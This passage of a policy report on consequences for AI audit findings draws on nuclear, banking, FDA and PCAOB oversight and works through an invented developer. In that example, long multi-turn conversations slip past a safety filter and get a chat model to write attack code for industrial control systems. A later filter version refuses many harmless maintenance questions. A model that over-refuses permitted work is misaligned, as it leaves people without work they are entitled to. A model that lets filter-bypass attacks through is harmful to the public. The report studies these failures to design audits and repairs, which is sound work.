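| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public | A shutdown order |

The thresholds trigger the actions directly, as the NRC (2017) explains, so an inspector who grades a finding "white" does not also have to argue for a supplemental inspection. Three white inputs in one cornerstone have the same effect as one yellow, which gives an operator a reason to fix moderate problems before they accumulate.

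Several rules stop an operator from avoiding consequences on a technicality. A finding counts from the inspectors' closing meeting with the operator, even if the NRC takes months to decide its colour, and it keeps counting during an appeal. If a performance indicator returns to green before the NRC has finished its extra inspection, staff open a parallel finding of the indicator's previous colour. A plant in column 4 stays there until it has met the commitments in the letter, even if it has no open findings.

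Senior officials can depart from the table, but they have to approve the exception openly. In February 2015, the NRC's executive director placed the Monticello plant in column 2, although it belonged in column 4 under the rules. A yellow finding had put the plant in column 3 in 2013, and the plant received a new security finding above green in the same quarter that the yellow one closed. The exception changed the NRC's response but not the findings' colours, so readers of the record can still see how serious the NRC considered each problem.

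It is harder to say whether the table makes plants safer. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), a group critical of the industry, described an Arizona plant whose owner blamed its first bad results on isolated events and statistical flukes. More inspectors came and found more such events, but the owner replaced the plant's senior managers only as its reactors fell into columns 3 and 4. Pressure seems to have worked there, but late. By contrast, one reactor in South Carolina spent 67.5% of the quarters in the group's count outside the best column, so extra oversight did not keep it out of trouble.

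### Findings at Silicon Valley Bank

US bank examiners have a looser system. An examiner who finds a serious weakness issues a "matter requiring attention" (MRA) or, if it is urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention" (MRIA), and the bank has to correct the weakness. If the bank does not respond, supervisors can lower the ratings they give it or take formal enforcement action, but they are not required to do so after a set number of findings.

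Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023 with 31 of these findings open. That was about three times as many as its peers had, according to News Sniffer's *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*, a copy of a news article. The Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, had issued 54 findings to the bank and its parent since 2019. Its own review gives most of the following record:

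| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | Rated the bank's management satisfactory and its liquidity strong |
| 2020–2022 | Noted weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk at three yearly examinations, without issuing a finding |
| 2021 | Told it to expect a formal agreement on information technology, then dropped the matter |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity, two of them urgent |
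| May 2022 | Issued urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Began work on an enforcement action, which they never completed |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding on interest-rate risk and planned to lower the rating |
| March 2023 | Had not finished the downgrade when depositors withdrew over $40 billion in a day |

The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* blames the bank's managers first, but also a supervisory approach that was "too deliberative" and kept gathering evidence. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. In some cases, staff took no action as a result.

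Others drew nearly the opposite lesson. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that the examiners already had considerable tools but used them on the wrong things. It likened their work to management consulting and said they needed to focus on the core financial risks that sank the bank.

The 31 open findings support both readings. About half concerned technology, data or outside vendors, and only one concerned interest-rate risk. Twelve were urgent, and three of those dated from February 2021 or earlier. A rule like the nuclear one, requiring formal action at three open urgent findings, would have applied two years before the failure. But all three were about technology and vendors, so the bank might have spent those two years improving its IT. Automatic escalation forces a response, but if inspectors have graded the findings poorly, the bank will respond to the wrong danger.

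### How bank regulators changed the rules in 2025 and 2026

US regulators have since acted mainly on the second reading. The Federal Reserve issued new principles for its examiners in October 2025 and expanded them in April 2026. According to *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), staff may now issue an MRA or MRIA over a threat to a bank's soundness only if the weakness has significantly harmed the bank's finances or has a "significant probability" of doing so. Enforcement action over an unsafe practice requires an "abnormal" probability of "abnormal" harm, where "abnormal" means substantially more than significant. Staff record lesser problems as observations, which do not bind the bank.

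If a bank finds a serious weakness itself and promptly starts a reasonable repair, examiners will normally treat the weakness as an observation too. They should also rely on the bank's internal auditors to confirm repairs, unless those auditors are ineffective. Silicon Valley Bank would have fallen under that exception after May 2022, when examiners criticised its internal audit. The Federal Reserve's *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (24 September 2026) adds guidance on further issues.

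The other two federal bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, adopted a similar test in a binding rule that took effect on 2 November 2026. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) says that examiners may issue an MRA for an imprudent practice only if it has materially harmed the bank's finances, could reasonably be expected to, or puts the deposit insurance fund at material risk. They may also issue one for an actual violation of banking law. The threshold is lower for riskier banks. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) notes that the Federal Reserve did not join the rule.

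Critics told the OCC and FDIC that weak policies and procedures can be early signs of financial trouble. The agencies replied in the Federal Register (2026) that this did not match their experience, and cited the 2023 bank failures as a reason to focus on material financial risks. In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap the limits on bank examiners, warning that they could obstruct oversight of growing AI-enabled risks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

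Federal Reserve supervisors have already closed or downgraded "a number of" existing findings to fit the principles, according to American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*. A fall in open findings in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that banks are better run.

AI auditors can adopt half of this reform. Keeping trivial findings away from the board makes it easier for directors to notice the failing filter, and leniency for problems that developers have found and begun to fix gives them a reason to look for problems. The threshold of probable material harm would work badly in AI audits. An examiner can estimate what a rise in interest rates would do to a bank's capital, but an AI auditor can seldom show that a missing review procedure will probably cause a disaster. Most findings about a developer's processes would therefore become optional advice.

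### Pausing releases after a failed comprehension audit

The fullest proposal for attaching consequences to AI audit grades, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026), concerns how well people understand their own work. According to the paper, AI now writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Someone still approves that code, but approval means little if nobody understands what the code does. In the open-source AI projects examined for the paper, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by more than half between early 2024 and mid-2026, whether or not the code showed signs of being written by AI.

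An auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and questions the people responsible for it. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and lasts perhaps 90 minutes. It is called at short notice so that nobody can cram. The staff may use AI to find and display files but not to produce answers. For every important aspect of the work, at least one of them must have understood it when the work was approved. They need to know the design, code and process thoroughly and the results reasonably well, but they need not explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully can.

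The auditor then gives one of three grades:

| Grade | Basis | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Adequate understanding of everything the auditor examined, perhaps with small gaps | Optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | A gap in a noncritical part, or one left by a departed colleague | A deadline, a responsible manager and a follow-up audit of that gap |
| Failure | One critical gap, or a pattern of gaps in something important | A pause in releasing anything that depends on the work, until the company has fixed the gap; a deadline and a responsible executive |

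The pause covers internal use and testing as well as public release. This matters because recent serious incidents involved models that the public could not yet use. Consequences then increase with the severity of the failure and with the responsible unit's other recent failures. A unit that fails repeatedly, or whose failure affects a critical system, loses its authority to release anything, and the company must roll back the affected releases and add safeguards. If failures are systemic, the company must also revise its safety framework.

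If staff miss the meeting, the work gets the status "unable to assess" and stays on hold, as after a failure, until the meeting takes place. Staff can correct a draft report and appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal unless staff fix the gap first. Individuals face no discipline for a poor result, because that would give them a strong reason to bluff.

Auditors choose some work at random and some because of warning signs, such as a fall in code review. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 45 random audits to have a 90% chance, so warning signs matter more when failures are rarer.

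In one of the proposal's two invented cases, a team answers well about its design but fails on a follow-up question. In the other, a team that took a shortcut under deadline pressure passes because it understands exactly what it put off. The grade therefore measures the team's understanding rather than danger. A team could pass while fully aware that its filter fails 60 times in 100, and a separate safety finding would have to cover the filter.

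The size of the penalty also depends on how much other work relies on the audited work, which the grade does not measure. A failure on a small internal tool delays little, but the same failure on code that every training run uses could stop the company's main release. The auditor will know this when choosing between "failure" and "conditional pass". The auditor also can only monitor the company's engineering and research leaders, who enforce the pause.

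No developer has yet tried any of this. In the proposed pilot, two auditors would carry out at least 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 auditor hours and 150 hours of staff time. One criterion for success is that the auditors' separate ratings agree at least 90% of the time. This is easier to meet than it looks, because two auditors who each passed 95% of topics at random would agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²).

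### Do harsh consequences produce mild grades?

An auditor who knows that "failure" will stop a lucrative release may find reasons to write "conditional pass" instead. If that happened often, automatic consequences would make the grades less reliable and leave boards worse informed.

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether automatic consequences make AI auditors reluctant to give severe grades, and the evidence from other fields is suggestive at best. CMS worried that its rule on repeated harm in nursing homes had reduced citations for serious problems. But Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors also held back from harsher action, even though escalation was left to their judgement. Removing automatic consequences may therefore just move the reluctance from the grade to the decision about what to do.

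Part of the effect is also reasonable. Suppose an auditor is unsure whether a finding is Critical and thinks that missing a Critical finding would do 10 units of damage. If wrongly calling it Critical would also do 10 units of damage, the auditor should choose Critical when its probability is above 50%. If a Critical grade triggers a pause, and a wrong pause would do 30 units of damage, that threshold rises to 75%, because 0.75 × 10 equals 0.25 × 30. An honest auditor who wants more proof before stopping a release will therefore give milder grades on average, even without bribes or threats.

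This suggests that the auditor should grade only the harm and record confidence separately, and that the rule for consequences should use both. A Critical finding with weak evidence could lead to a short hold while a second team repeats the test, and a Critical finding with strong evidence could lead to a full pause. A mistaken three-day hold does much less damage than a mistaken three-month pause, so the auditor has less reason to lower the grade when the evidence is weak.

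The nuclear system's responses also escalate in fairly small steps, so a difference of one colour rarely decides between no action and a shutdown. Officials can make exceptions to the response a colour calls for, which gives them less need to bargain over the colour itself. An AI developer's board could have the same power, provided that the board gives written reasons and the auditor publicly reports each use.

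Testing the objection would also take little effort. Auditors could grade the same written cases in two randomly chosen groups, only one of which knows that a Critical grade pauses a release. If that group uses Critical less often, the consequence is affecting the grades. The comprehension pilot could not show this, because its results would not bind the company and its auditors would not face the same pressure. In real audits, a cluster of findings just below Critical would be a warning sign, and colleagues who do not know what is at stake could regrade a sample.

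If consequences distort the grades a lot, the best response is to make the consequences of neighboring grades less different, or to have someone other than the grader decide what follows. Dropping consequences altogether would protect the grades, but findings alone don't always prevent failure, as Silicon Valley Bank failed with 31 of them on file.

### Consequences for the four grades

The following table applies these ideas to the example scale of Critical, High, Moderate and Low. The developer would adopt the table before the audit. The deadlines are illustrative, and no study shows that 30 days works better than 45. They are short because a developer may replace its model within months, before a slow correction is made.

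| Grade | First action | Deadline for correction | Who must know | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Within 24 hours, switch off the affected function or block the path to harm with a tested safeguard. Pause every release that relies on what failed. | Before the function returns or the release goes ahead | The board within 24 hours; the relevant regulator within 72 hours | Withdraw the model and tell the public that a Critical finding is open |
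| High | Within 7 days, put a temporary safeguard in place. Release no new model that relies on what failed. | 30 days | The board within 7 days | Restrict the affected function to vetted customers, inform the regulator and repeat the audit within 90 days |
| Moderate | Within 30 days, agree a plan and name the person responsible | 90 days | The board, in its next regular report | Apply the High row |
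| Low | None | 12 months, or the next audit if that is sooner | Managers, through the audit report | Apply the Moderate row |

Four rules complete the table:

- **Accumulation:** three open Moderate findings in one area, such as monitoring, bring the consequences of a High one.
- **Repeats:** a finding whose grade has risen because it is a repeat gets the consequences of the higher grade. A repeat that stays at High, the highest grade repetition alone can produce, goes straight to the last column.
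- **Missing grades:** a finding marked "not yet graded" counts as High if it might open a path to deaths, until the auditor has graded it.
- **Exceptions:** the board may change a consequence in writing, but never a grade.

At the invented developer's first audit, the failing filter is graded High. The developer has a week to add a temporary safeguard, perhaps by ending long conversations about industrial control systems, and 30 days to add such conversations to its tests and repair the filter. In the meantime, it cannot release a new model that depends on the filter. It has 90 days to make sure its weekend alerts are read on time, and a year to correct a phone number.

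At the second audit, the filter fails again for the same reason. The grade is still High, but the developer must now restrict the affected function to vetted customers at once, inform the regulator and accept another audit within 90 days. The finding on weekend alerts has risen from Moderate to High because it is a repeat, so the developer must now bring the problem under control within 30 days.

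## Following a finding until it is closed

A 30-day deadline for a High finding works only if someone then checks whether the developer has removed the problem. At the invented developer, that check failed after the first audit because the auditor reused the same 100 long conversations that engineers had trained the filter on. The filter blocked them, and the auditor closed the finding. A year later, 55 of 100 new conversations got past the filter.

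### The steps from response to closure

To prevent this, an auditor can take every finding above Low through the same steps:

1. The developer replies in writing by a deadline. It accepts the finding or disputes it with evidence, names one person as the owner, and lists what it has already done to limit the harm.
2. The owner identifies the cause. "The filter misses long conversations" only restates the failure. "Nobody has the job of writing long conversations for our tests" is a cause, because the company can remove it.
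3. The developer corrects the failure itself, here by repairing the filter.
4. The developer looks for the same cause elsewhere and removes it. If the tests for the biological-weapons filter also lack long conversations, they need the same change.
5. The owner hands over evidence, such as test results, release records and the new procedure.
6. Someone who did not work on the correction checks it.
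7. The auditor closes the finding or, if the check fails or the deadline passes, escalates it.

For a Low finding such as the wrong phone number, a corrected plan and a test call are enough.

Companies are tempted to stop after the third step, because by then the auditor's example no longer reproduces the problem. The fourth step usually takes longer and involves teams the audit did not fault, so the finding's owner needs enough authority to change those teams' work.

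For High and Critical findings, the auditor or another outside party should do the check. AI developers accept this in principle. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, lists confirming that safeguards work among the uses of outside assessments in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). For Moderate findings, an internal audit team may be enough if it reports directly to the board, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues recommend in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025).

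### The FDA's 15 working days

The FDA asks drug makers to answer a Form 483, the list of an investigator's observations, within 15 working days. In March 2026, it published its first draft guidance, which is not binding, on these replies (Hogan Lovells' *FDA issues guidance on responding to Form 483 observations*). Companies do not have to reply (RAPS's *FDA drafts guidance on best practices*), but the FDA states in the draft that the reply "may be the primary or a key component" in its decision on further action (King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Responding to FDA Form 483 Observations*). A good reply can therefore help a company avoid the worst inspection class. The FDA will not normally delay a warning letter to read a late reply.

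Many repairs take longer than fifteen working days. Cooley's *Is FDA Moving the Goalposts on 483 Responses?* (2026) advises companies to describe the interim measures that will protect patients until the repair is complete. The FDA wants correction plans that it can measure and verify. In its warning letters, it often assesses whether a company found the root cause, supplied documents and made the correction, according to McDermott's *FDA Form 483 responses*.

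AI auditors can copy the practice of requiring a quick reply to a finding and allowing longer for the correction. A reply deadline of fifteen working days suits a Moderate finding, for which the developer has 30 days to agree a plan. For a High finding, the whole correction is due within 30 days and waiting for the reply could take up three weeks of that, so five working days would be better.

Two features of the FDA's practice are less suitable for AI audits. First, a company's promises can influence its class. An AI developer's reply should change a grade only if it shows that the auditor got the facts wrong. Second, companies can expect the FDA to check their plans at a future inspection. If an AI auditor came back a year later, the developer might already have replaced the model, and nobody would learn whether the repair had worked.

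### Criticisms that stay private for a year

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit US public companies. When it criticises a firm's quality controls, such as how partners supervise their staff, it leaves the criticism out of the public version of its inspection report. The criticism stays private permanently if the firm addresses it within 12 months.

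PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) describes how a firm submits evidence of what it has changed and PCAOB staff recommend whether to accept it. The Board then decides on each criticism separately. If it decides against the firm, the firm has 30 days to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission for a review, and the PCAOB publishes the criticism unless the Commission overturns the decision. Staff expect annually inspected firms to share a draft plan within 60 days of the report, which leaves ten months to improve a weak plan.

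The staff apply five criteria, which would also work for an AI finding:

| Criterion | What the staff ask | A reply about the filter that would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Does the firm now do something different? | Managers remind engineers of the existing test policy. |
| Relevance | Does the change address the criticism and its cause? | The company hires more people to read monitoring alerts. |
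| Design | Is the change suitable and broad enough? | The company adds long conversations to the tests of this filter only. |
| Implementation | Was the change in operation by the deadline? | The new tests will start with next year's model. |
| Execution and effectiveness | Does the change work in practice? | The new tests exist, but release managers skip them. |

PCAOB's *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations*, a staff paper that the Board has not adopted, compares accepted and rejected corrections at 34 firms. The staff found that first-time criticisms were far more likely than repeats to receive a favourable decision. Rejected corrections were often too narrow, such as a review checklist that covered only the areas named in the inspection report. Narrow repairs can also hide a repeat finding in AI, as happened with the filter's training data. Other rejected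 corrections were documented but mostly not carried out. At one firm, only two of the seven partners who needed a training course attended it. The staff also reject unsupported assertions, such as that everyone at the firm exercises due care.

Under one of the staff's principles, a strong correction can lead to a favourable decision even if later inspections find the same problem again. This may be fair when the question is whether to publish a criticism of a firm that has tried hard, but it would be dangerous in AI. A filter that fails helps an attacker just as much however hard its developer tried to fix it, so a failed retest should always keep an AI finding open. The staff also hold that good results at a later inspection can't make up for a poorly designed correction. That principle is worth copying, so an AI developer should not be able to close a finding with one good test result while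 the cause of the problem remains.

#### How often the PCAOB publishes

The PCAOB publishes its criticisms of firms fairly often. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* (2017) draws on 158 published sets of criticisms from 2004 to 2012, or about 18 a year. Large firms are among those criticized. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues* describes the fourth year in a row of such criticism for those two firms, along with newly published criticisms of nine others. The PCAOB also keeps a public list of firms that failed to satisfy it. It is hard to say what share of criticisms ends in publication, because those that firms correct in time stay private.

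#### Whether the delay helps

The case for delaying publication is that the threat of it gives a firm a reason to act, while privacy lets the firm discuss its weaknesses frankly with the inspectors. The high success rate for first-time criticisms fits this account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that first-time problems are easier to solve. The 12-month rule applies to every firm, so there are no firms without it to compare against.

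Meanwhile, companies and investors rely on the firm's audits without knowing about the problem. Aobdia, in *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firm's Quality Control System Deficiencies*, found that firms with more quality-control deficiencies also tend to do worse audits, so the missing information matters. The wait can also last far longer than a year. The PCAOB did not publish the criticisms in KPMG's 2014 and 2015 inspection reports until January 2019. A criticism that stays private may not be fully resolved, since the PCAOB's *Discussion Draft Staff Guidelines for Developing a Satisfactory Remediation Plan* sets the standard at "substantial, good-faith progress".

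A year would be much too long for AI. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a developer could release three more models before anyone outside heard of the problem. A short delay is easier to justify in AI than in accounting, though, because publishing the details of a working attack helps attackers.

An AI auditor could keep an attack private for as long as it works, but publish the existence and grade of any High or Critical finding that is still open at its deadline (30 days for a High finding). Corrected findings should also appear in the next public report. Under the PCAOB's rule, corrected weaknesses stay private, so outsiders cannot distinguish a firm that corrected ten serious weaknesses from one that never had any.

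### What AI developers do after outside findings

AI developers mostly face no procedure for following a finding until it is closed. Users, journalists and researchers who find a flaw in an AI system tend to keep it to themselves, email one company or post it on social media, according to the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*. Outsiders often cannot see whether the company then does anything.

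Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published on 18 November 2026, measures how much can be seen. They collected 449 evaluation reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed down the findings in stages:

| Stage | Findings |
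|---|---|
| All distinct findings in the 449 reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse and trackable: test results about an identifiable model or developer that may be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Those that also met significant-risk criteria set in advance | 179 |
| Those with no specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response | 154 (86% of the 179) |

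A report that the invented filter fails in 60 of 100 long conversations would probably count as adverse and trackable because it gives a test result for a particular company's safeguard, while a general observation that models are getting better at writing code would not. The 86% covers only the 179 most serious trackable findings, and the researchers did not look for a response to all 1,120.

To count as a response, a measure had to be specific, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. Only 25 findings received a response that met these criteria. If the filter's developer repaired it and announced "better protection in long conversations" without mentioning the outside test, the researchers would count that as no response, even if the repair was excellent.

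They also found uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 trackable findings (19%), but only one of these cases involved binding action. The other 39 may have put pressure on the developer, but the developer could lawfully ignore them.

The 86% does not measure how many problems companies left uncorrected, and the true share could be almost anything. If developers had quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. They may have stayed quiet because describing a repair can help an attacker look for what it missed. Some findings were also recent. Companies had less than four months to respond to one that appeared in August 2026 before the study came out. The 86% could also be too low as a measure of uncorrected problems, because a company can document a safeguard that does not work.

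Outside scrutiny has clearly led to change in some cases. Besides the 25 documented responses, developers have fixed problems that British and US government institutes found before release. Sometimes the prospect of scrutiny is enough, as when Anthropic noticed the gap in its incident search while preparing material for METR and widened the search. But companies mostly choose which repairs to describe, so these cases are weak evidence of how often developers act.

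The study does establish that outsiders usually can't tell whether a serious published finding led to anything. Casper and his co-authors conclude that formal rules for response, repair, verification and follow-up, like those for food, drugs and finance, could make developers respond more consistently. That seems right, and the first step would take little work. A developer could publish one line for each finding, giving its status and the date of any repair. An auditor with access to internal records could also check a random sample of the 154 to estimate how many the developers had fixed, so that people no longer had to guess about silent repairs.

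### What it takes to close an AI finding

#### A retest on new cases

After the developer finishes the correction, the auditor should write new cases of the same trick and keep them secret until the test. The auditor also has to try as hard as in the first test. If the first tester could rewrite each conversation ten times and the second gets only one attempt, the filter will look better even if it hasn't improved.

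The number of cases limits what a pass can prove. If none of 30 new conversations gets past the filter, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%. If none of 300 does, the rate is probably below 1%. Even at a 1% failure rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, so the developer still needs account monitoring to notice the attempts.

The auditor and the developer should agree on the passing score beforehand and limit the number of retests. A filter that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of blocking all 300 test conversations. If the developer repeats the test five times without changing anything, the filter's chance of passing at least once rises to 22%. Each retest should therefore follow a real change to the filter and use new conversations.

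#### A check for new faults

A correction can break something else. The easiest way to stop a filter from missing attack code is to make it refuse every question about industrial control systems, including those from engineers trying to keep a plant safe. The auditor should rerun the tests the old filter passed, such as the single-message requests, and add harmless questions that resemble the dangerous ones. If the new filter blocks far more of the harmless questions than the old one did, the correction is not finished.

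#### Reopening

Closure applies to the version the auditor tested. According to Gomez and colleagues, evidence about a model's behaviour goes out of date fastest, because models and attacks both change quickly. Evidence about surrounding systems, such as logging and access controls, lasts longer, and evidence about governance lasts longest.

A new model or a new version of the filter should therefore move a closed finding to "recheck due". The developer repeats the test with new cases before release, and the auditor reopens the finding if the filter fails or the developer skips the test. Automatically reopening every old finding at each release would be simpler, but it would fill the list with problems that nobody had seen return, and the board would soon stop reading it. For a process finding such as the unread weekend alerts, a recheck makes more sense when the process or the responsible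 team changes.

#### Closing a finding without a repair

Many AI findings rest on a developer's own promises, so a developer can remove the gap between promise and practice by deleting the promise. For example, if its framework promises to block attack code for industrial control systems and its filter lets that code through, the developer could delete the promise. Even if the promise was impossible to keep, as is sometimes the case, the model would still write attack code. The auditor should therefore record such a case as "requirement withdrawn", never as "corrected", and state publicly that the weakness remains. If the developer stops offering the affected function altogether, the auditor should record that instead, and reopen the finding if the function returns.

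### A completed finding record

A record has to identify exactly what failed. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts for *FLARE-AI*. Developers told them that to repair a flaw, they need to know the model, its version and how the user accessed it, but most of the systems record only the model's name or leave the rest to free text. The same chat model can behave differently on a website and inside another company's product, so an engineer who knows only the name may test the wrong setup and fail to reproduce the flaw.

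The following record covers the invented developer's second audit. The filter finding was a repeat, so the harsher consequences applied immediately, including another audit within 90 days.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | 2028-01, a repeat of 2027-01 |
| Requirement | The safety framework claims that the filter stops the chat model from writing code to attack industrial control systems. |
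| System | Model 5.1 with filter 3.2, through the customer interface, default settings |
| Evidence | 6 March 2028: 55 of 100 new long conversations got through. The audit file holds the transcripts and scoring rules. |
| Grade | High, repeat. Confidence is high in the failure and medium in the path to harm. |
| Owner | Head of safeguards |
| Immediate action | 7 March: the developer restricted the affected function to vetted customers and informed the regulator. |
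| Response | 10 March: the developer accepted the finding. |
| Cause | Nobody had the job of writing long conversations for the release tests. |
| Correction | 20 March: filter 3.3 reads the whole conversation instead of the latest message. 3 April: filter 3.4 also distinguishes attack code from maintenance code. |
| Wider action | From 3 April, a test team writes 300 new long conversations for each of the company's four filters before every release. No release can go ahead without the results. |
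| First check | 24 March, failed: filter 3.3 blocked all 300 new conversations but refused 64 of 200 harmless maintenance questions. Filter 3.2 had refused 7. |
| Second check | 4 April, passed: filter 3.4 blocked all of another 300 conversations and refused 9 of 200 new harmless questions. |
| Follow-up audit | 22 May: release records for model 5.2 show the new tests for all four filters. The auditor repeated a sample and got matching results. |
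| Closure | 24 May 2028, by a reviewer at the audit firm who took no part in the tests |
| Recheck due | Before the release of any new model or filter version |

If the auditor had tested only for attack code, filter 3.3 would have passed in March, and engineers at power stations would have lost a useful tool. The difference between 7 and 9 refusals in the second check could easily be chance.

The developer could lift the restriction on customers after the second check, one day before the 30-day deadline. The finding stayed open for another seven weeks because the auditor had not yet seen the new tests run before a real release. A written procedure would not have been enough because the first correction had failed.

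Even this record would not have revealed what happened to the weekend alerts, because the developer kept up its rota for four months and a check within 90 days would have found it working well. When a correction depends on people keeping up a routine, the record also needs to include a later, unannounced check, perhaps six months after closure.

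## What a pass tells the reader when almost everyone passes

Once a developer has closed its findings, customers usually see only a favourable conclusion or a certificate, not the failed checks and repairs. If nearly every developer gets the same result, customers cannot tell from that result or from the pass rate (the share of audited developers that end with a favourable result) whether the developers are good or the auditors are lenient.

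### Two auditors with the same pass rate

Suppose 100 developers apply for a certificate, and 70 of them meet the standard when the auditor arrives. A lenient auditor passes those 70 and 28 of the other 30, for a total of 98. A strict auditor passes the 70, tells each of the other 30 which faults it found, and passes the 28 that correct them all, so it also certifies 98.

All 98 developers certified by the strict auditor meet the standard. Of the 98 certified by the lenient auditor, only 70 (71%) do, and the other 28 are false passes. An outsider cannot tell from a 98% pass rate which auditor produced it.

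Bayes' rule gives the chance that a developer with a certificate is sound:

P(sound | pass) = s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × f)

Here, s is the share of developers that are sound when the auditor decides, a is the chance that a sound developer passes, and f is the chance that an unsound one does. For the lenient auditor, s is 0.70, a is 1 and f is 28/30, so the result is 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.28), or 0.71. For the strict auditor, corrections have raised s to 0.98 and f is 0, so the result is 1.

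The pass rate is the denominator of this fraction, and it combines sound and unsound passes. An outsider who knows only that 98 of 100 developers passed can't tell how many of those passes were sound. If the outsider also knew that 30 of the 100 had started out unsound, they could work out that at least 28 of those 30 had either improved or passed while still unsound. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many AI developers start out unsound.

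A certificate is worthless if unsound developers are as likely to pass as sound ones, whatever the pass rate. An auditor who tossed a coin would fail about half the applicants and might look strict, but customers would learn nothing from the certificates. A low pass rate therefore doesn't prove that the auditor is good, and a high one is a reason to ask more questions.

### How much a verdict can reveal

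Information theory sets a ceiling on how far a verdict can help readers tell developers apart. The unit is the bit, the amount someone learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a share p of developers pass, a verdict carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits.

If half of developers pass, a pass/fail result carries 1 bit of information on average. If 98% pass, the average is about 0.14 bits, and most of that comes from the rare failures. A failure carries 5.6 bits, but only two developers in 100 fail, and a pass carries 0.03 bits.

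The limit on how much information a result can carry is just as low when almost everyone fails. Of the 2025 overall opinions under the Digital Services Act, 83% were negative, so each could carry at most 0.66 bits on average.

A verdict carries the maximum possible information only if the auditor is always right. Each of the lenient auditor's verdicts carries about 0.04 bits of information about whether a developer is sound. A customer who knew only that 70 of the 100 developers were sound would start with 0.88 bits of uncertainty about any one of them, so the certificate removes about 4% of that uncertainty.

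The strict auditor's customers also learn little by comparing developers, because 98 of the 100 are now alike. They can still trust any of the 98, but only if they know that the auditor is strict, which the certificate doesn't show.

### Telling developers apart and making them improve

A certificate can help customers choose between developers, and it can give developers a reason to improve. The 100 developers show that these two effects can come apart:

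| What happens | Developers with a certificate | Of these, sound | Sound developers among all 100 | Information about who is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict auditor, nobody corrects anything | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0.88 bits |
| Lenient auditor | 98 | 70 | 70 | 0.04 bits |
| Strict auditor, 28 developers correct their faults | 98 | 98 | 98 | 0.14 bits |

Customers learn most from the certificate when no developer corrects anything, but then 30 developers remain unsound. After the corrections, the certificate hardly helps customers tell developers apart, but a developer picked at random has a 98% chance of being sound.

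For safety, getting developers to improve matters more than helping customers choose between them. People who lose power because an attacker used a chat model to write code never chose its developer, so helping customers choose would do little for them. But improvement depends on the auditor being willing to refuse a pass. If developers know that 28 of the 30 unsound ones will pass anyway, they have little reason to pay for repairs.

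### Why a certifier may reveal almost nothing

Certifiers might prefer uninformative certificates even without bribery or carelessness. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, considered a certifier with no competitors. Sellers know the quality of their goods, buyers do not, and the certifier decides what to reveal. It profits most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, which all but the very worst sellers meet.

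For example, suppose products are worth between $0 and $100 to a buyer, with every value in between equally common. Without a certifier, buyers cannot tell the products apart, so they pay the average, $50, for any of them. Now suppose a certifier sells certificates for just under $50 to any seller who wants one, without testing anything. Buyers assume that a product without a certificate is worthless and offer nothing for it, so every seller with a product worth more than $0 buys a certificate. Buyers still pay about $50 and learn almost nothing, while the certifier collects nearly all the money. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) works through a version of this argument.

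Sellers pay for a certificate because buyers would assume the worst about a seller without one. Something similar could happen in AI if large customers refused to buy from developers without a certificate but never asked what the certifier had tested.

The result depends on strong assumptions, though. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. The example also assumes that sellers cannot change the quality of their products. When Albano and Lizzeri (2001) dropped that assumption in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, they found that a certifier gives sellers a reason to make better products, though not as good as if buyers could see quality for themselves.

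Sellers may also not know exactly how good their products are. The invented AI developer, for example, did not know that its filter failed in long conversations. Celik and Strausz therefore separate what a seller already knows from what a test would reveal. The certifier in their model offers a menu of contracts at different prices, and buyers can see which one a seller picks. A confident seller picks an expensive contract, so buyers learn how good the seller believes its product is.

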